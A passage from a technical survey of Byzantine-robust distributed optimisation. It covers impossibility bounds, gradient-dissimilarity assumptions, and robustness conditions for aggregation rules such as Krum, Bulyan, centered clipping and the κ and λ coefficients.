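Suppose n is even and f = n/2. One half of the workers behave as if their loss were $\frac{\mu}{2}\theta^2$, and the other half as if it were $\frac{\mu}{2}(\theta - c)^2$. Either half could be the honest one. If it is the first half, the honest loss has its minimum at 0, and if it is the second, at c. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to give the same output $\hat\theta$. The two loss gaps add up to

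$$\tfrac{\mu}{2}\hat\theta^2 + \tfrac{\mu}{2}(\hat\theta - c)^2 \ge \tfrac{\mu}{4}c^2,$$

so at least one of them is μc²/8 or more. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no finite ε works.

If f exceeds n/2, the same proof works with two separate groups of n − f workers. The remaining workers are Byzantine in both cases and stay silent. Randomising the output does not help, because the inequality also holds on average. Allouah and colleagues credit the limit of one half to Liu and colleagues.

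This argument is the same as the one with the shifted samples. We don't have to assume anything about shifts here, because requiring a small loss gap in both cases already rules out a constant output.

The workers within each half in this proof have identical losses, so the limit applies even when all honest workers have the same loss. In that case the limit is also tight, because with exact gradients and f < n/2, more than half of the messages are the same vector, and the server can use that vector. Any lower limit must therefore come from differences between honest workers, and proving one requires a way to measure those differences.

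### Measuring how far honest gradients differ

The older measure is G-gradient dissimilarity. It requires a constant G such that, for every θ,

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2 \le G^2,$$

where $g_i$ is worker i's gradient at θ and $\bar g$ is the honest gradient, the mean of the $g_i$ over the honest workers. The left side is the variance of the honest gradients. The trouble is that one constant has to cover the whole parameter space. Allouah and colleagues show with two data points that this can fail for every G, even in least-squares regression. Let the loss be $\frac12(\theta x_1 - x_2)^2$, where $x_1$ is the feature and $x_2$ the label. Worker 1 holds the point (1, 0) and worker 2 holds (0, 1). Then:

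- Worker 1's loss is θ²/2, with gradient θ.
- Worker 2's loss is the constant 1/2, with gradient 0.
- The average gradient is θ/2, and the variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit.

The two workers' losses both have their minimum at θ = 0 and differ only in curvature. Quadratic losses satisfy G-gradient dissimilarity only if they all have the same curvature, because otherwise the difference between their gradients grows with θ.

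Logistic regression with bounded features does have a finite G, because its gradients are bounded. But when Allouah and colleagues estimated G on MNIST with one digit per worker, the resulting error bound was too large to be useful in practice.

(G, B)-gradient dissimilarity lets the variance grow with the honest gradient:

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\bar g\|^2.$$

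The two-point example satisfies this with G = 0 and B = 1, since its variance θ²/4 equals the squared average gradient. The older condition is the case B = 0.

At a minimum of the honest loss the last term vanishes, so G² must be at least the variance of the honest gradients there. G can therefore be zero only if every honest gradient vanishes there. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, mention heavily over-parameterised models as a case where workers can have different losses and still share a minimiser. B captures differences in scale, which arise when some workers' gradients grow much faster than others' away from the minimum.

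Several pairs (G, B) can fit the same problem. Suppose half of the honest workers have loss θ²/2 and the other half have loss 3(θ − 1)²/2. Then the pairs (G², B²) = (1.125, 0.5), (0.75, 1) and (0.625, 2.5) all work. A larger B allows a smaller G, but G² can never go below 0.5625, the variance at the minimum.

### Constants for convex losses

For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues give a pair that always works. Suppose each honest worker's loss is convex and $L_i$-smooth, $L_{\max}$ is the largest of these constants, and the honest loss satisfies the PL inequality with constant μ and has its minimum at θ\*. Then (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity holds with

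$$G^2 = \frac{2}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta^*)\|^2, \qquad B^2 = \frac{2L_{\max}}{\mu} - 1.$$

The proof takes four steps:

1. The variance of the honest gradients equals their mean squared norm minus the squared norm of their mean.
2. Write each gradient as its value at θ\* plus the change since θ\*. Because (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², the mean squared norm is at most twice the mean squared value at θ\*, which is G², plus twice the mean squared change.
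3. For a convex $L_i$-smooth loss, the squared change is at most $2L_i$ times the amount by which the loss at θ exceeds its tangent at θ\*. Averaged over the honest workers, the tangents' slopes cancel, because the honest gradient at θ\* is zero. The mean squared change is therefore at most $2L_{\max}(\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta^*))$.
4. By the PL inequality, this is at most $(L_{\max}/\mu)\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\|^2$. Doubling it and subtracting the squared norm from step 1 gives the stated B².

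The value of G² is at most twice the minimum needed, but the value of B² is an upper estimate and may be further off. In the two-point example, $L_{\max}$ = 1 and μ = 1/2, so the formula gives B² = 3, although B² = 1 is enough. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) quotes a slightly smaller worst case for a strongly convex honest loss with L-smooth local losses, 2(L/μ − 1), which equals 2 here.

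### Three workers and an unavoidable error

Even when B = 0 and Byzantine workers are a minority, differences between honest workers leave an error that no algorithm can remove. Three workers are enough to prove it. One of them is Byzantine, and their messages match the losses

$$\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2, \qquad \tfrac12\theta^2, \qquad \tfrac12\theta^2.$$

Consider two possibilities.

- Workers 1 and 2 are honest. The honest loss is $\frac12(\theta - \frac z2)^2 + \frac{z^2}{8}$, with its minimum at z/2. The two honest gradients are θ − z and θ, and each differs from their mean by z/2, so G² = z²/4.
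- Workers 2 and 3 are honest. The honest loss is θ²/2, with its minimum at 0. The honest gradients are identical, so the same G is more than enough.

The server can't tell these cases apart, so it gives the same output $\hat\theta$ in both. Its loss gap is $\frac12(\hat\theta - \frac z2)^2$ in the first case and $\frac12\hat\theta^2$ in the second. The larger of the two is smallest when $\hat\theta$ lies halfway between the minimisers, at z/4. Both gaps are then

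$$\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac z4\Big)^2 = \tfrac{z^2}{32} = \tfrac{G^2}{8}.$$

Every output therefore has an error of at least G²/8 in one of the two cases. For example, when z = 4, the minimisers are 2 and 0, and the safest output, 1, has an error of 1/2.

The proof places no restriction on the algorithm. The bound holds even if the server runs forever, remembers every message and asks for whole loss functions instead of gradients, because the Byzantine worker answers every query as if its pretended loss were real. If the output is random, its expected error is still at least G²/8 in at least one case. The Byzantine worker can also follow the protocol with one false data point, so the bound covers attackers who can only poison data.

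The constant 1/8 can be raised. If worker 3 instead has the mirror-image loss $\frac12(\theta+z)^2$, the two possible minimisers are twice as far apart for the same G, so the unavoidable error rises to G²/2.

The proof extends to n workers if f of them have loss $\frac\mu2(\theta-z)^2$ and the rest have loss $\frac\mu2\theta^2$. When the first f workers are honest, the honest minimum lies at fz/(n − f), and the variance of the honest gradients is μ²z²f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Comparing the midpoint with the two minimisers as before gives

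$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\cdot G^2.$$

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) gives an earlier bound of this kind, of order (f/n)G²/μ. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) obtains a bound of the same order from quadratic losses on individual data points.

### How unequal curvature lowers the limit

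All the losses in the last proof have the same curvature, so B = 0 and the error stays finite up to f = n/2. When curvatures differ, far fewer Byzantine workers can make the error unbounded.

Suppose one of four workers is Byzantine. Worker 1 has loss $\frac32(\theta-z)^2$, worker 4 has loss $\frac32\theta^2$, and workers 2 and 3 have constant losses, like the worker with the data point (0, 1). If worker 4 is Byzantine, the honest loss is $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$ plus a constant, with its minimum at z. If worker 1 is Byzantine, the minimum is at 0. Workers 2 and 3 send zero gradients in both cases, so their gradients don't help the server tell the cases apart. Since z can be any number, the error is unbounded even though three quarters of the workers are honest.

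These losses satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity with G = 0 and B² = 2. In the first case, the honest gradients are 3(θ − z), 0 and 0, with mean θ − z and mean square 3(θ − z)², so their variance is twice the squared mean. The second case is the same with z = 0.

In effect this is the limit of one half again. Only two workers have losses that affect where the minimum is, and one of those two is Byzantine. In general, a given B allows a fraction 1/(1 + B²) of the honest workers to produce the whole honest gradient while the others send zero. If f is at least the size of that group, the Byzantine workers can impersonate a rival group with a different minimum. This happens when

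$$\frac{f}{n-f} \ge \frac{1}{1+B^2}, \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \frac fn \ge \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

For B = 0 the group contains every honest worker, and the limit is one half.

### The general lower bound

Allouah and colleagues combine both effects in one theorem. Suppose 0 < f < n/2, the honest loss is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex with μ < L, and the honest workers satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity with G > 0. An algorithm can be (f, ε)-resilient for all such problems only if

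$$\frac fn < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2.$$

With n = 3, f = 1, μ = 1 and B = 0, this is exactly the G²/8 from the three-worker proof. For losses that are not convex, where the target is a stationary point, the same construction gives a lower bound on the squared gradient norm of

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2.$$

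The proof uses three families of quadratics:

- f workers have loss $\frac\alpha2\|\theta-z\|^2$.
- n − 2f workers have loss $\frac{1}{2K}\|\theta\|^2$.
- f workers have loss $\frac\alpha2\|\theta\|^2$.

The middle family is always honest, together with either the first or the last. A large K makes the middle family's losses nearly flat, and K = ∞ gives the constant losses of the four-worker example. In both cases the honest loss has the same curvature,

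$$a = \frac{f\alpha + (n-2f)/K}{n-f}.$$

Its minimum is at 0 if the last family is honest and at fαz/((n − f)a) if the first family is honest. As with three workers, no output can do better than the midpoint, where the loss gap is a/8 times the squared distance between the minimisers.

The remaining step is to make that distance as large as the assumptions allow. Flattening the middle family helps because its workers then have only small gradients at a distant honest minimum, which keeps the variance that G has to cover small. But it also makes the curvatures less equal, and B limits how unequal they can be. K and z must therefore be chosen together.

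If f/n is at or above the limit, K can grow without bound. The proof sets α = μ(n − f)/f and lets ‖z‖² grow in proportion to K. When f/n is exactly at the limit, ‖z‖² cannot grow faster than this, because the slack in the dissimilarity condition shrinks like 1/K. The minimisers still move arbitrarily far apart, so no finite ε is possible.

Below the limit, the middle family has to keep some curvature. Allouah and colleagues choose

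$$\alpha = \mu(1+B^2), \qquad \frac1K = \mu\Big(1-\frac{f}{n-2f}B^2\Big),$$

which makes the curvature of the honest loss exactly μ, and then place z as far away as G allows. As f/n approaches 1/(2 + B²), 1/K falls to zero and the error bound goes to infinity.

With n = 20, f = 2 and μ = G = B = 1, the steep workers have curvature 2 and the middle workers 0.875. The point z lies about 1.70 from the origin, which puts the two possible honest minima at 0 and 0.378. The midpoint between these minima has a loss gap of 1/56, or about 0.018. With f = 6 the bound is 0.375, 21 times as high, and with f = 7 there is no finite bound.

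| B² | f/n must be below | Largest f for n = 20 | Lower bound on ε for n = 20, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 | G²/(64μ) |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 | G²/(56μ) |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | G²/(48μ) |
| 8 | 1/10 | 1 | no finite ε |

Using the mirror-image trick here, with the last family centred at −z, doubles the distance between the minimisers and quadruples every bound in the last column. Robust gradient descent can guarantee an error of the same form if its aggregation rule is accurate enough.

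The theorem concerns the hardest problem that satisfies the assumptions. A particular set of honest losses may be much easier, but G and B alone are not enough to determine whether it is.

### What a condition number of 100 permits

Suppose the local losses are convex and $L_{\max}/\mu = 100$. The formula for convex losses gives B² = 199, so the limit on f/n is 1/201. This limit allows no Byzantine workers among 200 and at most four among 1,000.

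Liu and colleagues' convergence proof for gradient descent has the same limit, because substituting B² = 2L/μ − 1 into 1/(2 + B²) gives their 1/(1 + 2L/μ). The lower bound shows that some dependence on curvature is unavoidable.

Because 199 is only an upper estimate of B², the true limit for such losses could be higher, but not much higher. In the construction with constant losses, f honest workers supply all the curvature of the honest loss, so each must have curvature μ(n − f)/f. This equals 100μ when f/n = 1/101, so one Byzantine worker in 101 is already too many for any algorithm that must handle every problem with $L_{\max}/\mu$ = 100.

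The relevant ratio compares the steepest local loss with the honest loss. The condition number of the honest loss can be misleading in both directions. It is 1, the lowest possible value, in the construction behind the error bound, even though B may be large. If all honest workers have the same quadratic loss up to a shift of its minimum, then B = 0 and the limit is one half, however badly conditioned that loss is.

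### Three meanings of "breakdown point"

The literature uses "breakdown point" for limits on an estimator, an aggregation rule and a whole training algorithm, and these limits can differ within the same system.

An estimator's breakdown point is the fraction of bad inputs at which its output can become arbitrarily large. The median's breakdown point in this sense is 1/2, and it does not depend on gradients, losses or B.

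The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is usually the fraction of Byzantine inputs up to which the rule has a finite robustness coefficient κ, meaning that the squared distance between its output and the honest mean is at most κ times the variance of the honest vectors. This is stronger than requiring bounded output, because the error must be zero when the honest vectors are identical. Gaucher and colleagues study a version of centered clipping with κ = 2f/(n − 3f), so their guarantee holds only for f/n < 1/3.

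A training algorithm's breakdown point is the fraction of Byzantine workers at which no bound on the honest loss holds. It depends on the data through B. No algorithm's breakdown point can exceed 1/(2 + B²), an upper bound described by Gaucher and colleagues.

A particular algorithm may have a lower limit than the ceiling for all algorithms. The standard proof for robust gradient descent requires κB² < 1. With B² = 2 and the version of centered clipping just mentioned, this becomes 4f < n − 3f, or f/n < 1/7. The clipping rule's own limit is 1/3, and the ceiling is 1/4. Between 1/7 and 1/4, the proof gives no guarantee for this algorithm, but nobody has shown that it must fail.

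Lower bounds differ in scope in the same way. Allouah and colleagues' theorem holds for every algorithm. Other results hold only for methods that learn about the workers through a given kind of rule, and these can be more pessimistic:

- *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) considers rules that work up to a fraction $\delta_{\max}$ of Byzantine inputs with an accuracy constant ρ. For some such rule, every method that relies on its output ends with an honest gradient norm of at least order $G\sqrt{\rho\delta}$, where δ ≤ $\delta_{\max}$ is the fraction that is actually Byzantine.
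- Ruan and colleagues prove that robust gradient descent cannot in general avoid a squared gradient norm of order κG²/(1 − κB²), where κ is the coefficient known for its rule.

No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). Substituting this value into Ruan and colleagues' expression gives fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f), which has the same form as the bound for all algorithms. The expression is larger for less accurate rules, which have larger κ. With n = 20, f = 2 and G = B = 1, it rises from 1/7 at the smallest possible κ, 1/8, to 1 at κ = 1/2.

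Faster algorithms may also tolerate fewer faults. The number of rounds that accelerated gradient methods need grows with $\sqrt{L/\mu}$ instead of L/μ, but existing proofs allow them less error in each gradient. Gaucher and colleagues convert these error limits into the fraction of Byzantine workers each method tolerates, taking B² to be as large as L/μ and ignoring constant factors. For L/μ = 100, ordinary gradient descent tolerates about one in 100, their own accelerated method about one in 1,000, and an earlier accelerated method about one in 100,000.

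## Conditions placed on the aggregation rule

The bounds in terms of κ hold for every aggregation rule with that coefficient, including rules nobody has invented yet. They can be this general because the rule enters a convergence proof in only one place. Let $R_t$ be the rule's output in round t, and let $\bar g_t$ be the honest gradient at $\theta_{t-1}$. With step size 1/L, the smoothness inequality gives

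$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_t) \le \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_{t-1}) - \tfrac{1}{2L}\|\bar g_t\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2L}\|R_t - \bar g_t\|^2.$$

Without the last term, this is the one-round bound for ordinary gradient descent. The last term bounds the harm from Byzantine workers in that round, and it depends on the aggregation rule only through the error $\|R_t - \bar g_t\|$. The honest loss falls as long as this error is smaller than the norm of the honest gradient.

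A convergence proof can be split into two stages. The first shows that a rule's error is small for any n vectors of which f are arbitrary, without reference to losses, step sizes or rounds. The second proves that training converges, using only that error bound and no other property of the rule. Six rules and four training algorithms then need ten proofs, one for each rule and one for each algorithm, instead of one for each of the 24 pairs.

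The bound is hard to choose because it must be strong enough for the second stage but weak enough for practical rules to satisfy.

### An angle condition and its price

Blanchard and colleagues proposed the first such condition, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. They assume that each honest vector is an independent draw of a random vector G whose mean is the true gradient g. The f Byzantine vectors may depend on the honest ones. For an angle α between 0 and π/2, a rule F has to satisfy two requirements:

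1. $\langle \mathbb{E}F, g\rangle \ge (1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 > 0$.
2. For r = 2, 3 and 4, $\mathbb{E}\|F\|^r$ is at most a linear combination of products $\mathbb{E}\|G\|^{r_1}\cdots\mathbb{E}\|G\|^{r_{n-1}}$ whose exponents sum to r.

The first requirement means that the average output has a positive component along the true gradient, so the average step goes downhill. A rule meets it if $\mathbb{E}F$ lies within distance $\|g\|\sin\alpha$ of $g$. The second requirement limits the size of the output relative to the size of honest gradients, because an output that is right on average can still occasionally be enormous.

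Blanchard and colleagues use these two requirements to prove that the gradient converges to zero with probability 1. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the parameters can move any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The proof also assumes that the loss is non-negative and three times differentiable, and that far from the origin its gradient points outwards enough for descent to bring the parameters back.

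For Krum to satisfy the definition, the noise has to be small compared with the gradient. Writing σ² for the total variance of an honest stochastic gradient and h = n − f for the number of honest workers, the condition is

$$\eta\,\sigma < \|g\|, \qquad \eta^2 = 2h + 2f\cdot\frac{(h-2) + f(h-1)}{h-f-2}.$$

With n = 20 and f = 2, η is about 7.1. Averaging over b samples divides the noise by √b. If one sample has noise 1, each worker needs about 5,000 samples per round when the gradient has length 0.1, and about 500,000 when it has shrunk to 0.01. The convergence theorem assumes this condition at every point, so the noise must vanish wherever the gradient does. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* argues that real training often violates this assumption of vanishing variance.

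The angle α in this definition depends on the noise and the gradient as well as on the rule, so Krum has no single value of α, and α cannot be used to rank rules. The definition also requires the honest vectors to share one distribution, which excludes workers whose data come from different distributions.

*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) extends the definition to faults that affect different workers in different coordinates, and shows that neither the mean nor Krum satisfies the extended definition. If 20 workers each send a vector with 20 coordinates, and each worker has one faulty value in a different coordinate, then every vector is corrupted. Krum returns one of the vectors it received, so its output is corrupted too. The coordinate-wise median still has 19 correct values in each coordinate.

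### Room to attack in high dimensions

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees convergence only to some stationary point. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) showed in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* how much freedom this leaves an attacker when the model has many parameters.

Suppose an honest gradient has d coordinates, each with standard deviation s. The expected squared distance between two honest gradients is 2ds². A Byzantine worker can send the honest mean with one coordinate shifted by a. The expected squared distance from this vector to an honest gradient is about ds² + a², which is at most 2ds² when a ≤ s√d. In a model with a million parameters, the attacker can therefore shift one coordinate by 1,000 standard deviations and still be about as close to the honest gradients, on average, as they are to each other. Krum compares only distances,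 so it may well select this vector. El Mhamdi and colleagues built an attack that exploits this leeway and reported that it was highly effective on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Their remedy was a second requirement on top of convergence, which El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) formalised in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*. Weak resilience means convergence to a stationary point with probability 1. Strong resilience also requires that, for every coordinate k, some honest gradient G satisfies

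$$\mathbb{E}\,|F_k - G_k| = O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

If the total noise σ is spread evenly, each coordinate has standard deviation σ/√d. The requirement then limits the shift in any one coordinate to a constant number of standard deviations.

Bulyan is the rule they designed to meet it:

1. Run Krum, move the winning vector to a shortlist, and repeat on the remaining vectors until the shortlist has n − 2f − 2 members.
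2. In each coordinate, take the median of the shortlist and average the n − 4f − 2 values closest to it.

The original Krum needs at least 2f + 3 vectors, and the last run in step 1 of Bulyan has exactly that many. Step 2 needs an honest majority on the shortlist even if all f Byzantine vectors reach it, so n − 2f − 2 must be at least 2f + 1, which gives n ≥ 4f + 3. With 20 workers, Bulyan therefore tolerates up to four Byzantine ones, half as many as the original Krum.

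*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) notes that Bulyan also inherits Krum's condition on the noise. Strong resilience restricts how the error is spread over the coordinates but not its total length, because d coordinate errors of size 1/√d give a vector of length 1. It makes steering training towards a bad minimum harder, but it does not guarantee that training avoids one, because the definition does not refer to the loss at the final point.

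El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the weaker guarantee is enough in practice against attackers with ordinary resources. They estimate that finding the most harmful vector that still looks legitimate would take about 10²⁰ operations per round with 100 workers and a billion parameters. But that estimate assumes a precision of one part in a billion, and the single-coordinate shift above requires little more than computing an average.

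Later conditions drop the coordinate-wise requirement and instead bound the length of the whole error vector, the bound needed for the one-round inequality. They still allow a rule's entire error to be in one coordinate.

### Bounding the expected error

Karimireddy and colleagues found a different defect, which appears even when every worker is honest. Suppose gradients follow the skewed density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1. The mean is 1.5, but the median is about 1.26, and adding workers does not remove the difference. In an experiment on MNIST, the researchers made each digit class half as common as the one before and gave 16 honest workers one image each per round. Training with the median, the geometric median or Krum reached only about 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes. These rules treated gradients from rare classes as outliers.

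Their definition therefore measures how close the output is to the honest mean. Suppose at most a fraction δ of the n workers are Byzantine, and the honest vectors are independent with

$$\mathbb{E}\|x_i - x_j\|^2 \le \rho^2$$

for every honest pair. A $(\delta_{\max}, c)$-robust aggregator must satisfy, for every δ ≤ $\delta_{\max}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|F - \bar x\|^2 \le c\,\delta\,\rho^2,$$

where $\bar x$ is the honest mean. Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the rule's breakdown point and c measures its accuracy below that point.

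At δ = 0 the right side is zero, so a rule set to tolerate no faults must return the plain average, which the median and Krum do not do. The bound also does not depend on how the noise compares with the gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any rule that satisfies the bound, combined with worker momentum, reduces the average squared gradient norm at a rate of order $\sigma\sqrt{(1/n + c\delta)/T}$ when all honest workers draw from the same distribution. They also show that no rule can guarantee an expected squared error below order δρ², so a better definition could improve only the constant.

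That constant can be too large to be useful. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that centered clipping satisfies the definition with c = 4,000 and $\delta_{\max}$ = 0.1, though they did not try to optimise the constant. At δ = 0.1 the bound is 400ρ², which allows the output to be 20ρ from the honest mean, even though two honest vectors are typically no more than ρ apart.

Centered clipping also needs a radius that suits ρ, and the server rarely knows ρ. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* later restated the definition for "agnostic" rules, which must work when ρ is unknown.

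### Expected bounds and worst-case bounds

A bound on the expected error can average over the sampling of honest gradients and over random choices made by the rule itself. Individual rounds can still have large errors, since Markov's inequality allows the squared error to exceed ten times its expected value with probability up to one in ten. Bucketing, for example, randomly groups the workers, averages the inputs within each group and passes the averages to a robust rule. This reduces the variance of the honest inputs on average, but Allouah and colleagues object that an unlucky grouping gives much weaker protection.

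For a deterministic rule, the expected bound already contains a worst-case one. Fixed vectors are a special case of independent random vectors, and for them ρ² is simply the largest squared distance between two honest vectors. The definition then becomes

$$\|F - \bar x\| \le \sqrt{c\,\delta}\;\max_{i,j}\|x_i - x_j\|.$$

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* takes an inequality of this form as its starting point. A rule is (f, λ)-resilient averaging if, for any vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any set S of n − f of them,

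$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x_S\| \le \lambda\,\max_{i,j\in S}\|x_i - x_j\|,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the mean over S. The server does not know which workers are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every S that could be the honest set.

This definition involves no probability distribution, so anyone can check a rule once, before training, and use the result with any model or dataset. The 2022 paper showed that Krum, the geometric median and four other rules satisfy the definition for every f < n/2. It then proved that training with any of these rules converges when workers send momentum, under the usual assumptions of smoothness and bounded variance. The proof does not need Blanchard and colleagues' limit on the noise.

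No rule can have λ below f/(n − f). Suppose n − f vectors are 0 and f vectors are 1. If S consists of the zeros, the largest distance between its vectors is 0, so the rule must output 0. But S could also consist of the f ones and n − 2f of the zeros. Its mean is then f/(n − f) and its largest distance is 1, so an output of 0 requires λ to be at least f/(n − f).

A drawback of λ is that a single unusual honest worker determines the right side. Suppose 17 honest workers send 0 and one sends 18. The honest mean is 1 and the variance is 17, but the largest squared distance between two honest values is 324. Assumptions about the data, such as (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, bound the variance but not the largest distance.

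### Honest variance as the yardstick

Allouah and colleagues replaced the largest distance with the variance. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for all vectors and every set S of n − f of them,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x_S\|^2 \le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2.$$

When the honest vectors are gradients, (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity bounds the variance on the right by $G^2 + B^2\|\bar g\|^2$. Substituting this into the one-round inequality shows that the honest loss falls whenever

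$$(1-\kappa B^2)\,\|\bar g\|^2 > \kappa G^2.$$

This is where the requirement κB² < 1 comes from. For B = 0, Allouah and colleagues prove that robust gradient descent with step size 1/L outputs a model with

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat\theta)\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\Delta}{T},$$

where Δ is the initial gap between the honest loss and its minimum. The server cannot observe the honest gradient, so it outputs the model at which the aggregate $R_t$ had the smallest norm. The first term is the error floor, and the second goes to zero as $T$ grows.

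If all vectors in S are identical, their variance is zero and the rule must output their common value. The bound has no additive slack, so a rule that makes even a tiny error in this case cannot satisfy the condition for any finite κ. When f < n/2, any two sets of n − f vectors share at least one vector, so two sets of identical vectors cannot require different outputs. When f = n/2, the two sets can be disjoint and require different outputs, so no rule can have a finite κ. This matches the limit of one half for training algorithms.

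The λ condition also implies this exactness, which the 2022 paper uses as a sanity check. The rule that averages the n − f shortest vectors fails it. If three honest workers all send 1 and two Byzantine workers send −0.99, the rule averages 1, −0.99 and −0.99 and returns about −0.33, which has the wrong sign. Centered clipping with a fixed radius τ fails more mildly. Even if it starts from the value that all honest workers send, f distant vectors can pull it away by up to fτ/n. A version with a finite κ therefore has to adapt its radius to the received vectors.

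### From κ to λ and back

Write $\mathrm{Var}_S$ for the variance in the definition of κ and $\mathrm{diam}_S$ for the largest distance between two vectors in S. The conversion from κ to λ starts from the identity

$$\sum_{a\in S}\sum_{b\in S}\|x_a-x_b\|^2 = 2(n-f)^2\,\mathrm{Var}_S.$$

To check it, write $x_a - x_b$ as $(x_a-\bar x_S) - (x_b-\bar x_S)$ and expand the square. The cross terms cancel in the sum because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The sum has (n − f)² terms, none larger than $\mathrm{diam}_S^2$, so $\mathrm{Var}_S \le \frac12\mathrm{diam}_S^2$. An (f, κ)-robust rule therefore satisfies

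$$\|F-\bar x_S\|^2 \le \kappa\,\mathrm{Var}_S \le \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathrm{diam}_S^2,$$

which is (f, λ)-resilient averaging with $\lambda = \sqrt{\kappa/2}$.

In the other direction, let i and j be the two vectors in S that are farthest apart. Then

$$\mathrm{diam}_S^2 \le 2\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2 + 2\|x_j-\bar x_S\|^2 \le 2(n-f)\,\mathrm{Var}_S.$$

(f, λ)-resilient averaging implies (f, κ)-robustness with $\kappa = 2(n-f)\lambda^2$. Converting κ to λ and back multiplies κ by n − f, so with 20 workers and f = 2, a κ of 1 becomes 18.

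The inequality between diameter and variance cannot be improved, because it is an equality when one honest vector is a, another is −a and the rest are 0. But perhaps no sensible rule loses the whole factor.

Minimum diameter averaging does lose a factor of order n. This rule finds the n − f vectors whose largest mutual distance is smallest and averages them. It has λ = 2f/(n − f), within a factor of two of the lowest possible value. Take n = 1,000 and f = 100 and place the vectors as follows:

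- One honest vector is at 1, 99 are a hair above 0, and 800 are at 0.
- All 100 Byzantine vectors are just inside −1.

The honest vectors have diameter 1. The Byzantine vectors together with the 800 zeros have a slightly smaller diameter, so the rule selects them and returns about −100/900. The honest mean is about 1/900. The squared error is 11.3 times the honest variance, so κ is at least 11.3. This is about 90 times the lowest value any rule can have, which is f/(n − 2f) = 1/8. In general, this construction gives κ ≥ (f + 1)²/(n − f − 1), which grows in proportion to n when f/n stays fixed.

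Minimum diameter averaging is nearly optimal in terms of λ, but its guarantee in terms of κ, which determines the error floor, gets worse as the system grows. For the same reason, a proof that uses only λ can overstate the error floor by a factor of n − f.

Deriving λ from a bound on κ can also give a smaller λ. The 2022 paper's λ for the coordinate-wise median grows with either the dimension or the number of workers, and reaches 4.7 for n = 20, f = 2 and a large model. Allouah and colleagues' bound on κ gives λ = 1.6 for the same n and f, regardless of the dimension.

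### What κ implies about the older conditions

To get from κ to the expected-error condition, we take expectations on both sides of the definition and apply the identity for $\mathrm{Var}_S$. This bounds the expected squared error by κρ²/2, which gives c = κn/(2f). If κ is of order f/n, c is a constant, but if κ stays near 1 as f/n shrinks, c grows without limit. For example, c is 500 when κ = 1 and one worker in 1,000 is Byzantine.

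The converse depends on independence. Karimireddy and colleagues require independent honest vectors, but Allouah and colleagues restate the condition without that requirement. In this form it implies (f, κ)-robustness for any deterministic rule that ignores the order of its inputs. Fix the vectors and shuffle the honest ones at random among the honest workers. Neither the output nor the honest mean changes, while the expected squared distance between two honest workers' vectors becomes

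$$\frac{2(n-f)}{n-f-1}\,\mathrm{Var}_S.$$

Therefore κ ≤ (2cf/n) · (n − f)/(n − f − 1), and the conversion weakens the bound almost not at all. The factor of order n arises only when a definition uses the largest distance itself.

(f, κ)-robustness also implies (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, as Bareilles and colleagues note, provided the noise is small enough. If honest vectors are independent with mean g and variance σ², the honest mean also has expectation g, so

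$$\|\mathbb{E}F - g\| = \|\mathbb{E}(F-\bar x)\| \le \sqrt{\kappa}\,\sigma.$$

The angle requirement follows with $\sin\alpha = \sqrt\kappa\,\sigma/\|g\|$ whenever this value is below 1. The moment requirement follows because the length of F is at most a constant times the sum of the honest vectors' lengths. For Krum with n = 20 and f = 2, the known bound on κ reduces the required ratio of gradient to noise from 7.1 to 2.6. The angle requirement still needs a minimum ratio because it has no meaning when g = 0, whereas the κ condition needs none because it measures distance rather than direction.

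### One coefficient per rule

A rule that is (f, 1)-robust is also (f, 2)-robust and (f, 100)-robust. A published κ is therefore a value that someone managed to prove, and comparing two published values may compare the proofs instead of the rules. Bareilles and colleagues remove this ambiguity by defining the coefficient as the worst ratio that can occur:

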